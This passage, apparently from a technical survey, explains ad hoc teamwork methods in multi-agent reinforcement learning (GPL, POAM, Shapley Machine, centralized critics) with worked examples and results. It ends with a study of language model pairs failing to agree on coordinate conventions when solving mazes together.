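3. A second graph network estimates the learner's return for each joint action as a sum of individual and pairwise terms, Q(s, **a**) = Σ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ). All agents share the networks that compute these terms, so the sum works for any team size.
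4. The learner averages this joint value over its teammates' likely actions and picks its own action with the highest average.

If robot 1 is the learner and pⱼ(aⱼ) is the predicted probability of teammate j's action, the average is

Q̄(s, a₁) = Q₁(a₁) + Σ pⱼ(aⱼ) [ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Q₁ⱼ(a₁, aⱼ) ] + Σ pⱼ(aⱼ) pₖ(aₖ) Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ),

where the sums run over the teammates, or pairs of teammates, and their actions.

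Suppose robot 1 meets a stranger in the aisle. The pair earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and keeping left is worth an extra 0.2 to robot 1 because it has to turn left afterwards. If GPL predicts that the stranger will keep left with probability 0.3, left is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and right is worth 0.7, so robot 1 keeps right. If it had picked the best joint action, it would have kept left, because both keeping left is worth 1.2.

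Unlike VDN, GPL can't assume that every agent will choose its own best action, so its learning target, r + γ max Q̄(s′, a₁′), takes the maximum only over the learner's own actions. With four teammates and five actions per agent, computing the average Q̄ takes 275 individual and pairwise terms, compared with 3,125 joint actions.

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues tested GPL in three games. In a foraging game, some objects take several agents to collect. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must corner a prey, and in FortAttack, defenders shoot attackers trying to reach a fort. Teammates of random types entered and left during episodes. Teams had up to three agents in training and up to five in testing, and in FortAttack these limits applied to both sides. The table shows average test returns.

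| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 2.32 | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| Graph network, with predicted actions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Graph network alone | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Q-learning with placeholders for absent agents | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.2 | −4.8 |
| DGN, a joint training method for changing teams | 0.64 | 2.2 | −6.0 |

The last two methods trained whole teams, and the test then placed one agent from each team with partners it had not trained with. These agents did better with their original partners. DGN's graph network suits changing teams, yet DGN did worse than MADDPG in all three games, so unfamiliar partners are a more likely cause of the failure than changing team sizes.

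GPL's pairwise terms also let the learner benefit from its teammates' experience. In FortAttack, if another defender shoots an attacker within range and the learner's return improves, the shared network raises the value of shooting in that position for every defender, including the learner. Without these terms, the learner has to discover the value of shooting itself, and trained attackers often shoot it first.

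GPL originally required a full view of the state. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues extended it to partial views by adding networks that estimate the hidden state. Autoencoders, which learn to compress observations into a vector and reconstruct information from it, gave the highest returns and generalised better to new team sizes and teammates. Methods that track many guesses about the state in parallel better represented teammates the learner could not see, but did not achieve higher returns.

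### Several trained agents among strangers

A warehouse might use several robots from each of two manufacturers. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues call cooperation in such mixed teams N-agent ad hoc teamwork. Each episode has a team of M agents. N of them run policies that the algorithm trains, and the other M − N are unfamiliar teammates. N varies between episodes.

Training one learner and copying it is not enough. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. A single trained agent plays with two strangers, who each independently choose 1 with probability ⅓. If the trained agent chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one stranger chooses 1, which has probability 2 · ⅓ · ⅔ = 4/9. If it chooses 1, the team wins when both strangers choose 0, which has probability ⅔ · ⅔ = 4/9. Training therefore gives it no reason to prefer either action.

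When two copies of this agent play with one stranger and each copy chooses 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(⅓ + p). This is at most 4/9, and only 0.31 if training happened to end at p = 0.7. Two agents that train together can split the roles, with one always choosing 0 and the other always 1. The team then wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which happens with probability ⅔. In an experiment where the best possible return was 50, jointly trained agents earned 48.9 and copies of a single learner earned 22.5.

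The jointly trained agents used POAM, which adds a model of the teammates to IPPO. A recurrent encoder turns each agent's own history into a vector describing the rest of the team, and the actor and critic both take this vector as input. During training, two decoder networks predict the teammates' observations and actions from the vector, so that the encoder learns to put useful information in it. All the trained agents share parameters. The critic also learns from the strangers' experience, since they play competently from the start, but the actor learns only from its own actions.

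Wang, Durugkar and colleagues tested POAM in a three-agent pursuit game and four StarCraft battles. It reached higher final returns than all the baselines in three of the five tasks. In the other two, the battles of 8 against 9 and 10 against 11, IPPO trained with the same mixed teams but without the teammate model eventually matched it. Both methods did worse with unfamiliar teammates, trained from new random seeds, than with familiar ones. With the unfamiliar teammates, POAM did significantly better than IPPO in the same three tasks and slightly better in the other two.

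The total team size M stays fixed in each of these tasks, and only the number of strangers varies. The same is true of *PACT* (2025), a method that mixes several groups of strangers in one team. Good results in these tests therefore do not show that a team can cope with losing or gaining a member, whereas GPL's tests did show this for a single learner. In a pursuit task for drones and four-legged robots, Li, Xue and colleagues let unfamiliar partners join or leave during an episode. Their method, HOLA, gradually widens the range of partners and environments during training. It did better than MAPPO and the other baselines, and its policies worked on real robots without further training.

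### Shapley Machine: sharing the credit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Shapley Machine* that the values POAM's critic networks assign to agents are not guaranteed to reflect the agents' contributions. Their remedy draws on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides a team's earnings by giving each member the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all joining orders. If robot 1 would earn 1 alone, robot 2 nothing alone, and both 3 together, robot 1 adds 1 by joining first or 3 by joining second, so it receives 2. Robot 2 adds 0 by joining first or 2 by joining second, so it receives 1.

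Computing this directly requires the value of every possible subteam. Shapley Machine instead trains the critics to satisfy three properties that define the Shapley value. Symmetry means that agents that contribute equally receive equal shares, and POAM's design already provides this. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the team's value. An extra loss term encourages this, and each agent learns from an adjusted reward,

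Rᵢ = R − Σ (Vⱼ − γVⱼ′),

where the sum runs over the other agents, and Vⱼ and Vⱼ′ are agent j's values now and at the next step. The third property, linearity, means that shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. Wang, Li and colleagues connect it to learning targets that average returns over several numbers of steps. They let the longest return look as many steps ahead as there are possible groups of agents, which is 7 steps for three agents and 31 for five.

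The adjusted reward is the team reward R minus what the other agents' values already predicted. Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.9, V₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and V₃ stays at 0.2. Robot 1's adjusted reward is then 1 − (0.5 − 0.27) − (0.2 − 0.18) = 0.75. If V₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, its learning error is 0.75 + 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.8. The other two robots get the same error, because substituting Rᵢ into any agent's error gives R + γ Σ V′ − Σ V, with both sums taken over the whole team. This is VDN's error with state values in place of action values. The agents' values can still differ because the agents have different histories.

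Shapley Machine did better than POAM in the pursuit game and the two smaller StarCraft battles, and about equally well in the two larger ones. The link between groups of agents and steps is a modelling choice, and other numbers of steps sometimes did better in later tests by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. Those tests also included a version without the efficiency property. The full method did best in every task except the largest battle when the unfamiliar teammates came from familiar algorithms with new seeds. When they came from algorithms not seen before, the version without efficiency did about as well or better in most tasks. The uncertainty was large, but credit rules that suit familiar kinds of teammate may not suit new ones.

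### What still follows CTDE

POAM is a CTDE method by the test used earlier, because training uses every agent's observations and actions, including those of unfamiliar teammates, while each agent needs only its own history at execution. GPL fits less well because the learner still uses its joint value to choose actions after training. MAT-NAHT, a version of the Multi-Agent Transformer for mixed teams, controls all the trained agents with one central policy, so those agents' execution is centralised.

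POAM's critic takes only one agent's history as input, and central critics have usually received only the trained agents' histories. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether critics should receive the strangers' histories too. In its example, two trained agents and four strangers earn 1 if all six choose the same number, 0 or 1. The strangers are equally likely to be a group that mostly chooses 0 or one that mostly chooses 1. The trained pair chooses 0 with probability 0.8, so it earns an average of 0.52 per step with strangers who mostly choose 0 and 0.07 with strangers who mostly choose 1.

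A critic that cannot identify the group compares every reward with the overall average of 0.30. A critic that receives the strangers' histories compares it with 0.52 or 0.07, depending on the group, so the random choice of group affects the update less. For action 0, this lowers the variance of the advantage from 0.221 to 0.124. If the pair chooses 0 only 20% of the time, the extra information raises the variance instead, because the critic's values then mostly reflect how well action 1 does. Lyu and colleagues' finding that central critics add noise does not apply directly here, because these critics estimate V.

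In experiments, critics that had the unfamiliar teammates' histories did at least as well in every comparison as critics that did not. In the StarCraft battle of 8 against 9, they raised returns by between 0.5 and 1.0 for the version of POAM with a central critic, depending on the kind of unfamiliar teammate. For MAT-NAHT, the differences in that battle were not statistically significant.

These methods assume that somebody can record the strangers' observations during training. That is easy when the strangers are frozen policies in a simulator, but a manufacturer would need realistic stand-ins for a rival's robots. Some methods for a single learner make a similar assumption. For example, according to *RecBayes* (2025), ODITS first trains its agent with a full view of the state and its teammates' actions. Critics argue that this stage defeats the purpose of ad hoc teamwork under partial views,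 and *RecBayes* proposes a method that doesn't need this information. The choice of stand-ins also affects the results. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, points out that there is no standard set of test teammates, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

### Language models that have to agree on a convention

Language models can discuss a convention before relying on it, which the robots in the aisle cannot do. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether 32 models do this well. Pairs of models had to solve a 6 × 6 maze. Each model had a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The models could write freely, but both had to agree to each move. They had not trained together for the task.

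Most models could solve the mazes alone, even with the information split across two maps. Nearly all did worse when paired with an independent copy of themselves. In one exchange, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and its partner answered in (column, row). The start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was hard to notice.

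When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 went first, its message usually defined a coordinate system and requested the missing information, but when it went second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without o3. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may be smaller now.
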